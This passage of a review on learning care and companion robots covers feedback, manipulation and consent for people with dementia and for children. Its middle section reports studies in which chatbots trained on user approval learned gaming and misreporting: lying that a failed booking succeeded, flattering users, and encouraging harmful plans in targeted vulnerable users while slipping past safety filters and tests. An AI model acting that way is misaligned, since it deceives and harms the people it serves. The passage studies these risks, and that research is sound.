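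Robots could learn from experts instead, for example by watching a therapist respond to patients. In dementia care, the experts are often relatives and clinicians who already have too much to do. Akinrintoyo and Salomons found that sessions were most often missed because carers were unavailable, even though their robot needed no teaching. One participant, a 98-year-old man they call Henry, completed no sessions because he depended on a carer's help.

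Newer systems still rely on carers. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes such a system for use at several dementia care sites.

Pooling training data across robots would reduce the work for each person. Kubota and Riek describe an algorithm for several robots that choose activities for different people and share data on how those people react. It aims to minimise regret, the reward the robots miss by not always choosing the best activity for each person. The parameter ε is an upper limit on how much any two people's reactions to the same activity can differ. If ε is small, sharing data among M robots lowers the guaranteed limit on their total regret by a factor of M. If ε is large, the algorithm relies less on shared data, and the guaranteed limit is at most a constant factor higher than if each robot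 learned alone.

The researchers tested this algorithm only on artificial data. In a real nursing home, the robot would use one resident's reactions to help choose activities for her neighbour, and the first resident would probably never know.

### How well the robot can read its user

Even when a person's preferences are stable, a robot may misread them. Kubota and colleagues cite a test of the Facial Alignment Network, facial analysis software that locates points such as the corners of the mouth. It was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but significantly less accurate for those with dementia. If software consistently misclassifies contented faces as blank, a longer training period will not correct the error.

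A care home might use such software to warn staff that a resident is becoming agitated. If it misses the signs, staff may arrive only after someone is hurt or distressed, and if it raises too many false alarms, they may start to ignore it. Kubota and colleagues also warn that a robot that offers activities at the wrong level of difficulty can make people lose confidence in their abilities.

Different signals can also conflict. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, includes a pilot study in which the humanoid robot Pepper led exercises for eight people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Those with lower cognitive scores seemed less happy but looked at the robot more. The link with happiness was strong (a correlation of 0.80), but the link with gaze was weaker (0.42) and could easily be chance in a group of eight.

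If the pattern is real, a robot would infer that these participants disliked the exercises if it learned from their smiles, but that they liked them if it learned from their gaze. They may have been unhappy or just less expressive, or they may have stared at Pepper because it confused them.

Whether someone uses a robot is also an unclear signal of whether they like it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons asked participants for one session a day and counted 37 missed sessions. Participants missed ten because no carer was available, eight because of technical failures, six because they had trouble with the tablet, and six because of other priorities, such as visiting grandchildren. Only seven reflected a loss of interest. A robot that treated every missed session as dislike would have been wrong about at least 24 of them. Session length could instead lead it to infer wrongly that someone liked it. One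 participant, Georgia, completed only one session, but it lasted 65 minutes, twice the average.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, and participants in the same study gave clear and specific opinions. Gideon's partner found the robot's questions repetitive, but Gideon said he didn't mind, because he repeated his puzzles too. If the robot had learned from his partner, it might have dropped questions that he didn't mind.

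Ratings were less informative. All eight participants who completed a questionnaire about robots gave the lowest possible score for negative attitudes. Like the children's star ratings after the French games, such answers give a robot nothing to learn from. Kubota and Riek also caution that people may answer questionnaires according to an ideal rather than truthfully.

These findings come from people who could understand a study well enough to join it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recruited only people with enough capacity to consent. In *The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia* (Wu, Pu and Moyle, 2024), all 11 participants with mild cognitive impairment who spent five weeks with a programmed robot gave written consent. The findings therefore provide little information about feedback from people with late-stage dementia, who may no longer be able to say what they want.

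### More than ten ice lollies a day

A robot can also interpret a person's wishes correctly and still learn to harm her. Moharana and colleagues ran workshops in which 13 family carers designed robots and modelled them with foam shapes. One carer, whom the researchers call Kenneth, looked after his wife, who had dementia, cancer and diabetes. After a long period of stomach trouble, ice lollies were the only food she enjoyed, and she wanted more than ten a day. Kubota and colleagues, who retell the story, add that too many upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar.

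Kenneth found it hard to refuse her lollies because they gave her so much joy. He imagined a robot that would bring her a few and then tell her firmly that she had had the last one for the day. The robot would be the "bad guy", and he could mildly agree with it.

Kenneth's robot would only need to follow a limit. If it instead learned from his wife's facial expressions, it would soon bring her a lolly whenever she asked, and perhaps before, because each lolly would make her smile and each refusal would upset her. The learning would be working as intended, so more feedback would strengthen the habit.

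Her stomach ache would come too late to correct it, because the simple rule from the French lessons applies each reaction to whatever the robot has just done. If she felt ill two hours after her sixth lolly, while the robot was playing her favourite song, the rule would lower the value of the song.

A developer could include her health in the reward, but someone would then have to decide how much it counts. Suppose each lolly gives one point of pleasure, while the first does 0.1 points of harm, the second 0.2, and so on. If pleasure and harm count equally, the robot will stop at nine lollies. If harm counts three times as much, it will stop at three. Her feedback cannot determine the right weight, which might reasonably differ between a woman with cancer who enjoys no other food and someone who can expect to live with diabetes for decades.

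What the robot should do also depends on whether the woman can decide for herself. An older woman who understands what the lollies do to her blood sugar is entitled to eat ten a day, and a robot that refused to give them to her would be overriding her choice. The same may be true of a woman with dementia.

Kubota and colleagues discuss three ways to divide control between a user and a care robot. If the user always has the final say, she keeps her independence, but the robot may be unable to step in when she climbs on an unsteady chair. If the robot can overrule her, it may prevent an accident, but they cite Sharkey and Sharkey's warning that this could lead to "authoritarian robotics". In the third, the robot explains why she should wait, or distracts her with something else she likes.

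Distraction is gentler, and many family carers already use it. A robot might become very good at it by learning which songs and topics hold her attention. But Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that distraction still restricts her autonomy. It is also a poor training goal, because a robot rewarded whenever she stops asking gets the same reward whether she is content or has given up.

Other people's feedback may also conflict with the person's own. Kubota and colleagues imagine a woman who enjoys baking, a carer who does not want her to use the oven and a clinician who advises against desserts. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2024), in *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, include care partners and the facility among the influences on how a robot should behave. A robot that learned from all of them would need a rule for whose wishes prevail, and averaging their feedback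 would favour whoever spent the most time with the robot.

If such a robot did harm, some writers would hold its users responsible because it had learned from them. Kubota and colleagues call this kind of blame antiquated. It would be especially unfair to Kenneth's wife, who would have trained the robot just by enjoying her food.

### Robots that know their users too well

Poor learning causes most of the safety problems, but Kubota and colleagues identify two other risks, social isolation and manipulative design, that may grow as a robot learns more about its user.

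A robot that has learned exactly what a woman likes may become easier company than her family. She may then spend less time with other people, and her carers may feel comfortable leaving her alone with it for longer. Some carers would welcome this. Moharana and colleagues found that carers wanted robots to stay in the background in early dementia but to take over some of the carers' own interactions with the person in the later stages, to ease the emotional burden.

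People can become fond of a robot that does not learn. In the study by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, a woman called Esther, who lived alone, said she talked to the robot in the morning and sometimes before bed. Four of the nine participants asked to keep it for longer. Relatives sometimes joined the sessions, so a robot can also give a family something to do together.

Kubota and colleagues warn that taking a robot away may distress someone who has become attached to it. Research projects usually remove the robot when they finish, but Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, notes a lack of follow-up studies on the ethical consequences after projects end.

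Manipulative design, often called "dark patterns", tricks people into doing things they do not want to do. Kubota and colleagues imagine a robot that recommends a sponsored meal kit to a woman with dementia and asks for her credit card number. A company could also make its robot hard to switch off, or give it a cute appearance so that people share more with it. These examples are hypothetical, and the researchers describe the subject as largely unexplored in robotics. Dementia makes such tricks more dangerous because it gradually weakens a person's ability to spot them and report them afterwards.

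## How a learning robot can change the person who trains it

A learning robot can become manipulative even if nobody designed it to. Its reward depends on how a person reacts, and there are usually several ways to get the same reaction. A woman may smile because the robot has helped her, flattered her or hidden a mistake from her. If the robot learns only from the smile, all three earn the same reward.

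Feedback is gameable when a system can win approval in ways that harm or mislead the person giving it. This can happen even when the person isn't gullible, because people can't penalize mistakes they don't see.

### Why influence can pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse programs that choose articles for users of media platforms. Such a program receives a reward when a user clicks. The articles she reads can change her interests, and therefore what she clicks on later. The program can therefore increase its reward either by finding articles that suit her or by changing her so that she clicks more predictably. They call the second method user tampering. In their small simulation, a standard trial-and-error algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, then got steadier clicks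 by showing them articles that matched their new views.

This kind of tampering pays only if the system takes later rewards into account. Suppose a companion robot's reward is the time a woman spends with it, and it can look sad when she gets up to leave. The first sad look annoys her and costs the robot 1 point. After that she feels guilty and stays a little longer, which earns 0.2 points on every later day. Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward that is *n* days away by γⁿ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The sad look is therefore worth:

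−1 + 0.2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −1 + 0.2γ/(1 − γ)

The robot learns to look sad if γ is above about 0.83, because the total reward is then positive. When γ is 0, only today's reward counts and the total is −1. When γ is 0.9, the total is +0.8.

A robot with a low discount factor can still game its reward in simpler ways. The imagined robot that brought a woman with diabetes too many ice lollies did not need to plan ahead, because each lolly made her smile immediately.

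### Chatbots trained on approval

The most detailed experiment on gameable feedback used chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In most settings, a second copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up from users and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

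| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Lie that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's good mood after trying it | Leave out the risks |
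| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection.

At first, all the simulated users gave gameable feedback. Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model received short notes about each user, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

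In another version, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour. The model still learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first have made the model more careful.

Adding standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to subtler steering, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filtering model's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception, but it still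 let many of these conversations through.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores but did not remove the behaviour. General tests seldom include the cues that trigger it.

Researchers have since built more specific tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure both a language model's manipulative tactics and changes in what participants believe and do. Such a test could still miss manipulation that targets people unlike any of its participants.

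### Why a small minority is enough

Let *f* be the share of users whose feedback is gameable, and R the average approval from each group. The system's average reward is:

(1 − *f*) · R(ordinary) + *f* · R(gameable)

If the system can tell the groups apart, it can maximise the two terms separately by choosing the best behaviour for each group. A smaller *f* shrinks the second term but does not change which behaviour maximises it.

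Suppose ordinary users approve of 80 per cent of honest replies and 10 per cent of harmful ones, while gameable users approve of 50 per cent and 90 per cent. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the averages are:

| Strategy | Ordinary users | Gameable users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 50% | 79.4% |
| Harmful with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

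Targeting gets higher average approval, but by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only that average would hardly notice the difference. Learning may also be slower, because only one conversation in 50 rewards the harmful behaviour.

A system that cannot tell the groups apart has to treat all users alike. With these figures, harmful replies would then increase its expected reward only if more than 64 per cent of users were gameable. If the system has some clues about who is gameable, harmful replies increase its expected reward with any user who is more than 64 per cent likely to be gameable.

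Williams and colleagues also tested a version in which both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. If a clue appeared in the two groups at those same rates, and half of all users were gameable, a user who showed the clue would have a 79 per cent probability of being gameable. If only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the probability would be 7 per cent. Harmful replies would increase the model's expected reward in the first case but not in the second.

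Being in a small minority gives people some protection when a system has only weak clues about who is gameable. In the 2 per cent experiment, the notes made gameable users easy to identify. A robot that lives with someone for months would probably collect better clues than a chatbot gets from two messages.

### Evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, noting that repeating the experiment with real people would be costly and might be unethical. Some settings were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and harmful choices put the simulated users in a good mood. The same behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not make the model much more harmful. The experiment therefore shows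 a model exploiting weaknesses that users already had, but not changing those users in a lasting way.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to win "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about one message in a thousand. They also trained them for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million real prompts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

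That version also used "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This kind of gaming was more silly than dangerous, and the researchers do not report that the model targeted vulnerable users. But the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses closest to those of a companion robot.

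A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

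The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' positive response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode cannot show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

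Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggest why approval can mislead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. It was well below average when they had acted on its words or judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

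These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how common harmful influence was. Learning from human preferences does not have to make a chatbot more manipulative, but it may not correct the problem either.

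### From chatbots to robots

A robot with few actions, such as the preschool robot Tega with its seven mild responses, has fewer ways to do harm. If its actions are harmless however often and in whatever order it performs them, gaming hardly matters. But the ice-lolly robot needs only one action to make someone ill, and even a simple robot can influence people through timing. A robot seal that could only move or lie still might learn to lie still until someone stroked it.

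A personalised robot learns from only one person, so *f*, the share of users whose feedback is gameable, is either 0 or 1. If that person's feedback is gameable, the robot does not have to distinguish her from other users, and there is no feedback from ordinary users to improve its policy. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to become worse when a developer trains a separate model for each user.

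However, one person gives a robot few reactions to learn from. Tega's policy was still changing after several weeks, and a robot that learns so slowly may never discover a complicated way to influence anyone. Pooled training removes this protection, because a robot can start with tactics learned from thousands of other people. The chatbot results therefore apply most directly to a talking robot that combines pooled training with a memory of its user, and least to a robot seal that learns a few habits from one person's touch.

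### How easily robots influence people

Gaming also depends on whether people respond to a robot's influence, and young children seem to do so more readily than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) adapted a classic test of group pressure in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth. They tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a UK primary school. About half did the task alone, and the others sat with three small humanoid robots that answered first and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

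In those 12 rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who worked alone, and 74 per cent of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Each round had two wrong options, so random errors would have matched about half the time. In the six rounds where the robots were right, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the robots had not simply distracted the children.

The researchers also tested 60 adults, who were swayed by other people's wrong answers but not by the robots'. The study did not test children with human companions, so it cannot show whether children follow robots as readily as they follow friends. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots.

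Teenagers may fall somewhere in between. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 students with an average age of 16.5 each worked on a geometry problem with a talking robot head. All of them produced evidence for the right solution before the robot argued for a wrong one. Three students accepted the wrong solution at once, 11 accepted it after a debate and eight did not accept it. One of the two experimenters in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a script that used neutral language and avoided flattery or claims to authority.

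Robots can sometimes sway adults too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people conformed to a group of robots. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants followed a robot's advice on how to divide resources in 22 of 36 attempts. The researchers suggest that people may underestimate how much such a robot persuades them, though the study was too small to show which of the robot's features mattered.

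There is less evidence about older people, and it does not suggest that they believe whatever a friendly robot tells them. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes an experiment in which older adults liked a robot that seemed kind and touched them, but trusted it significantly less after it made a mistake with medication. They could see that mistake, however, and gaming works best when the person notices nothing wrong. Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, note that nobody had examined how a robot's facial expressions and inclusive behaviour together affect older adults. None of these experiments was designed to test people with dementia.

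People also wrote or planned the persuasion in these robot experiments. The chatbot studies show systems learning tactics that win approval, and the robot studies show that some people follow robots. There is no experiment in which a robot learns from a child or an older person how to influence that person.

### Approval as evidence of consent

A resident's smiles are good evidence to a care home that she is happy to go on training her robot only if she would smile less when she objected. Suppose that, before the robot learns, she smiles in 80 per cent of sessions if she is content and in 20 per cent if she is not. If staff initially think the two are equally likely, seeing her smile in one session raises the probability that she is content from 50 to 80 per cent.

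Now suppose the robot has learned how to make her smile, and the figures rise to 98 and 80 per cent. After a smile, the probability that she does not object is now only 55 per cent. A session without a smile becomes more informative, because the probability that she objects is then 91 per cent, compared with 80 per cent before the robot learned to make her smile. Staff should therefore take signs of refusal seriously even when they are rare.

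Continued use has the same weakness. If a robot has learned to look sad when its user leaves, the time she spends with it partly reflects how well that look keeps her there. She may still enjoy its company, and being open to influence does not mean she lacks capacity. Telling her how the robot learns might make her more wary, but would not make her smiles as informative as they were before. Reactions that the robot has had less chance to shape, such as what she says about it when it is out of the room, would be better evidence.

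## Consent and assent when the robot's behaviour will change

Valid consent requires disclosure, understanding, free choice and capacity. Continued learning complicates all four, because the robot keeps changing after the person has agreed to it and may also change how they feel about it.

### What people would need to know

Nobody can say exactly what a learning robot will do in six months' time, but its developer can say how it will change and within what limits. Before agreeing to train it, a person would need to know:

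- which signals train the robot, including ones she might not think of as messages, such as how long she stays in the room
- what the robot may learn to do, and what it will never do whatever feedback it gets
- whether her reactions change only her own robot or also a model that serves other people, and which company owns that model
- how to stop the learning, whether she can keep the robot if she does, and what nobody can undo afterwards

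Disclosure is much simpler when a robot does not learn. *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* describes a care robot that had a camera and a microphone but stored no sound or pictures. The only data it kept were how much each resident drank, which someone entered by hand. A researcher could explain this in two sentences, and the explanation would still be true at the end of the study.

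The hardest point to explain is often who else will use the data. *Informed consent in dementia research* (Diaz, Birck and Bradshaw, 2025) reports on a meeting in Luxembourg where 29 people discussed the consent forms of two European projects. Some had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and others were their carers or supporters. Many people affected by dementia are open to researchers reusing their data, but those consulted wanted to know whether it would go to profit-making companies or leave Europe. Researchers often don't know this when they ask for consent, so the forms contain vague clauses.

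A robot's developer has the same problem if it might later pool the reactions it has collected. The developer could promise that nobody will use a person's reactions to train other robots without asking her again, instead of trying to predict every use.

People may also be watching users through the machine. Portacolone examined an on-screen companion through which technicians watched and interacted with users who had cognitive impairment. Users also need to know if a company's staff review recordings to check what a robot is learning.

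### Understanding a robot that changes

People can receive all these facts without taking them in. One carer in Luxembourg said she wouldn't read the whole form because she didn't have the time. Another participant would have recognised "lumbar puncture" but not the abbreviation "CSF". Participants suggested a warmer tone, pictures, and a short list of points after each section so that readers could pause. For a learning robot, "it does more of what makes you smile" would be a better start than "the system optimises an affective reward".

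A person who understands the robot well in January may misunderstand it by March because its behaviour can change. If it has changed, repeating the January explanation will not help, and someone has to show her what is different.

Children's understanding is less well studied. Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, ran family workshops at a science museum with Haru, a tabletop robot from Honda's research institute. Families first learned how robots see, hear, remember and use the internet. They then read stories about Haru in a home and stamped "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it could tell a girl's parents that she had eaten an extra cookie. For each question, the researchers explained which sensors Haru would use and asked again.

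In the six families analysed, children said yes significantly more often than their parents, and the explanations did not significantly change people's answers. This is weak evidence that explanations make no difference, because everyone had already taken a lesson about sensors and six families are too few to reveal a modest effect. One boy did change his answer after hearing that Haru would photograph a bedroom, but his mother had also just said no.

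Some children could judge who should have the information. In one story, Haru noticed from a boy's frown that he was confused by his homework. A mother asked her daughter whether she wanted a robot to take and store pictures of her face, and the girl replied, "It's okay, if it's my personal one." She had made the distinction between personalisation and pooled training herself. Every family also refused to let Haru tell a toy company what car a child wanted.

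The researchers left out three children aged five and six because the children could not engage meaningfully with the materials. Younger children might do better with a demonstration than with a booklet. The stories were also about a robot that records and remembers, so the workshops do not show whether children understand a robot whose behaviour changes.

Adults may not know how to explain it either. Read, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Child Centred Ethics (CCE)*, cite a study in which students designing technology with children struggled to decide what to tell the children when asking for consent.

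### Can people choose freely?

Some of the pressure to agree also arises in research without robots. One participant in Luxembourg wanted time to discuss a study with his children, but said that people must either sign or be left out, and sometimes sign "out of desperation". Another warned that stressing the benefit to others with the same condition could make people feel guilty about refusing. A company could easily apply the same pressure by asking residents to share their reactions in order to help other people with dementia.

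Pressure can also come from the robot. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk and colleagues argue that informing people may not free them from a social robot's influence. A robot's face, lifelike movement and apparent emotion trigger social responses that may be partly biological. People can know that a robot is a machine and still feel watched, liked or obliged to help. The researchers argue that if those feelings determine a person's decision, it is not truly her own, however well informed she is.

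They therefore propose two design goals, congruence and autonomy. Congruence means that the robot's appearance matches its abilities and the user has an accurate picture of the robot. Autonomy means that the design does not manipulate or restrict the user's choice.

Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did tedious tasks and knew they could stop at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they obeyed because they believed it could not respond to anything unexpected. Berzuk and colleagues also cite a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script matched to their cultural background.

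These examples show that information is not always enough, but it may still help. More than half of the people in the first experiment did stop. To find out how much the information helped, researchers would have to compare them with people who did not know they could leave. Berzuk and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not include such a comparison. The line-judging experiment by Vollmer and colleagues also showed that adults do not always follow robots.

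The argument may also rule out consent that is normally valid, such as that of a person influenced by a kind nurse or an eager grandchild. Berzuk and colleagues reply that people in a relationship influence each other, whereas a robot is not vulnerable in return and may have abilities that its appearance hides. Their reply is stronger for a learning robot, which can find out by trial and error what influences a particular person.

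A robot has little influence over someone who has not met it, but it can put pressure on someone who knows it, for example by asking in a hurt voice whether it may go on learning. So people usually choose most freely at the start, when they know least about how the robot will change. Later they can see how it behaves, but they may have grown attached to it.

A robot that learns about a child can strengthen the child's attachment to it. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks studied 46 children aged eight to ten over five sessions in two months. The children stayed interested in the robot for longer when it remembered them and adapted to their interests. That is a benefit, but it could also make it harder for a child to say no in the fifth session than in the first.

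Some of this pressure is avoidable. Someone other than the robot can ask the question, in another room, after the person has spent a few days without it. The person also needs to be able to refuse the learning without losing the robot. Berzuk and colleagues point out that parents of an autistic child may feel obliged to accept a take-it-or-leave-it contract because they think the child needs the robot. A setting that turned off only the learning would give such families a better choice.

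### Capacity to decide about learning

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires others to presume that an adult has capacity and to give her all practicable help to decide. An unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity. She lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time only if an impairment of her mind or brain causes her to fail at least one part of the Act's four-part test.

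An assessor might apply the test to the question "May this robot learn from your reactions?" as follows.

| Part of the test | What the assessor could ask | An answer that would show the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | If you smile when the robot sings, what will it do? | "Sing more often." |
| Retain | The same question a few minutes later | The same idea in any words |
| Use or weigh | What might you like or dislike about that? | "It would know my songs, but I don't want it watching me cry." |
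| Communicate | Should we turn the learning on or leave it off? | A word, a nod, or pointing to one of two cards |

Under the Act, a person can have capacity even if she retains the information only for a short time. This works well for a single event such as a vaccination, but a robot may keep learning for months after she has forgotten that she allowed it. Her decision was valid when she made it, but she cannot withdraw a permission she does not remember, so someone has to keep reminding her.

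For a more detailed assessment, researchers can use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), a structured interview adapted to each study. It scores understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice, and has no single pass mark. Appreciation means recognising that the facts apply to oneself. A woman might correctly explain that some robots learn from faces but deny that the one on her table does.

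Dacunha, Ware and Rigaud raise a related concern, that people with impaired judgement may not truly understand what a robot is or what the therapy is for. But someone who talks to a robot seal as if it were alive may still know that it is a robot. For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (*BMC Geriatrics*, 2025), Ware, Rigaud and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals who had used robots with older people in and around Paris. Most thought that some people recognise the robot as an object and choose to treat it as a living thing. An assessor would have to ask the person what they believe, because their play doesn't reveal it.

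Researchers have used different methods to decide who can consent. *Mechanisms of impact and contextual aspects of a dementia special care unit* describes an observational study, without robots, in which researchers tested residents' capacity with a brief instrument from the University of California, San Diego. In *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, which analysed videos of people's faces as they reacted to robots, researchers used the stage of dementia instead. People rated 0 or 1 on a scale up to 3 consented for themselves. For those rated 2 or 3, relatives consented, and the researchers explained the study to the person in plain language and sought their approval.

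Judging capacity by stage of dementia is quick, but it doesn't account for differences between decisions. It could deny someone with moderate dementia a choice they can make, or leave someone with mild dementia to make a choice they aren't capable of making that day.

Many residents will lack capacity even after a careful assessment. *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* reports a trial of robot pets in eight care homes in Cornwall. Before it began, 30 residents gave their own written consent and authorised third parties gave it for another 53. The researchers encouraged staff to look for signs of assent throughout the trial.

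### Does stroking the robot count as consent?

People often show consent without words, for instance by holding out a hand for a nurse to take their pulse. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, use the law on intentional harm to distinguish several forms of consent that a robot might encounter. They focus mainly on what a robot may do to people, such as touching them or taking away their plates. The last column of the table extends their distinctions to a robot that learns from a care home resident.

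| Form of consent | Meaning | Would it justify learning from her reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | She is willing and says so | Yes, if she understands what she is agreeing to |
| Actual, inferred | She is willing and her behaviour shows it | Only if she knows the robot learns |
| Apparent | She is not willing, but others reasonably believe she is | Not if they know the robot has learned to make her smile |
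| Presumed | She has not agreed, but others reasonably believe she would | Rarely, because there is usually time to ask her |
| Constructive | The law allows a minor, justified act despite her objection | No, because nothing makes the learning necessary |
| Reluctant | She goes along with it unwillingly | A reason to stop and offer an alternative |

Sarathy and colleagues define actual consent as a state of mind, and treat words or gestures as only evidence of it. In their example, a head waiter asks a guest "May I?" The guest extends his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. The same gesture would not permit the waiter to search him. Similarly, a resident who opens her arms to a robot seal has agreed to hold it, but if nobody has told her that it learns, she has not agreed to train it.

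One example of reluctant consent is a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with a past trauma. The driver might have a legal defence, but should still notice her discomfort and consider another route. Care staff who see a resident close her eyes and tolerate a robot can follow the same advice.

### Assent and dissent at four, at nine and without words

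A four-year-old can assent to playing with a robot now. She shows this by going up to it and staying when she is free to leave. Saying "yes" to an adult is weaker evidence, because young children's answers to yes-or-no questions can be biased in either direction. Letting her choose between the robot and a box of bricks would reveal more. If she hides her face, goes silent or heads for the door, adults should treat this as dissent, even if she agreed a minute earlier. She may understand that the robot reacts to her smile once she has seen it happen, but her assent can hardly cover months of the robot's learning or the sharing of its model with strangers.

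A nine-year-old can assent to more. The eight- and nine-year-olds who taught French to the robot JD assented after meeting it and practising. An adult can ask a child of this age to explain in her own words what the robot learns from and who will use the results. Read and colleagues mention a project in which 14- to 18-year-olds assented to different levels of participation. A nine-year-old could probably manage a simpler version, in which she could agree to play with the robot but refuse to let it learn from her face. Her parents would still need to give permission, but that would not replace her own assent.

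When people no longer speak, staff have to rely on their behaviour. The professionals whom Ware and colleagues interviewed watched for people turning away, grimacing or shouting. They stressed that staff need to know a person's history, health and dislikes to interpret these signs. One psychologist explained that residents or their relatives give general consent to activities on admission, and staff then look for assent to each activity.

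The professionals differed on what counts as refusal. A geriatrician said even slight disagreement does. An activity leader thought there might be something to build on if a person did not scream, cry or try to leave. A psychologist described placing the robot on a seated patient and watching for interest, without necessarily asking for explicit consent.

Ware and colleagues recommend the stricter approach, in which staff adjust or stop the session at any sign of withdrawal, distress or disengagement. Their study covers what professionals say they do. It includes no interviews with older people or families, and the professionals had used only a few kinds of robot.

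The psychologist's gradual approach may suit a robot with fixed behaviour. But a learning robot would start to learn from the woman as soon as it touched her lap, before anyone knew whether she wanted it there. Staff could keep the learning off until she has shown interest, and they could let her initiate contact. *Distributed agency in HRI* describes a study in a home for people with severe dementia where only the residents initiated close or physical contact with the robot. The researchers did not approach the residents with questions, because making decisions can easily overwhelm people with dementia.

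When a person cannot consent, permission to train a robot has to come from a decision they made earlier or from someone who represents them, even if they welcome the robot warmly.

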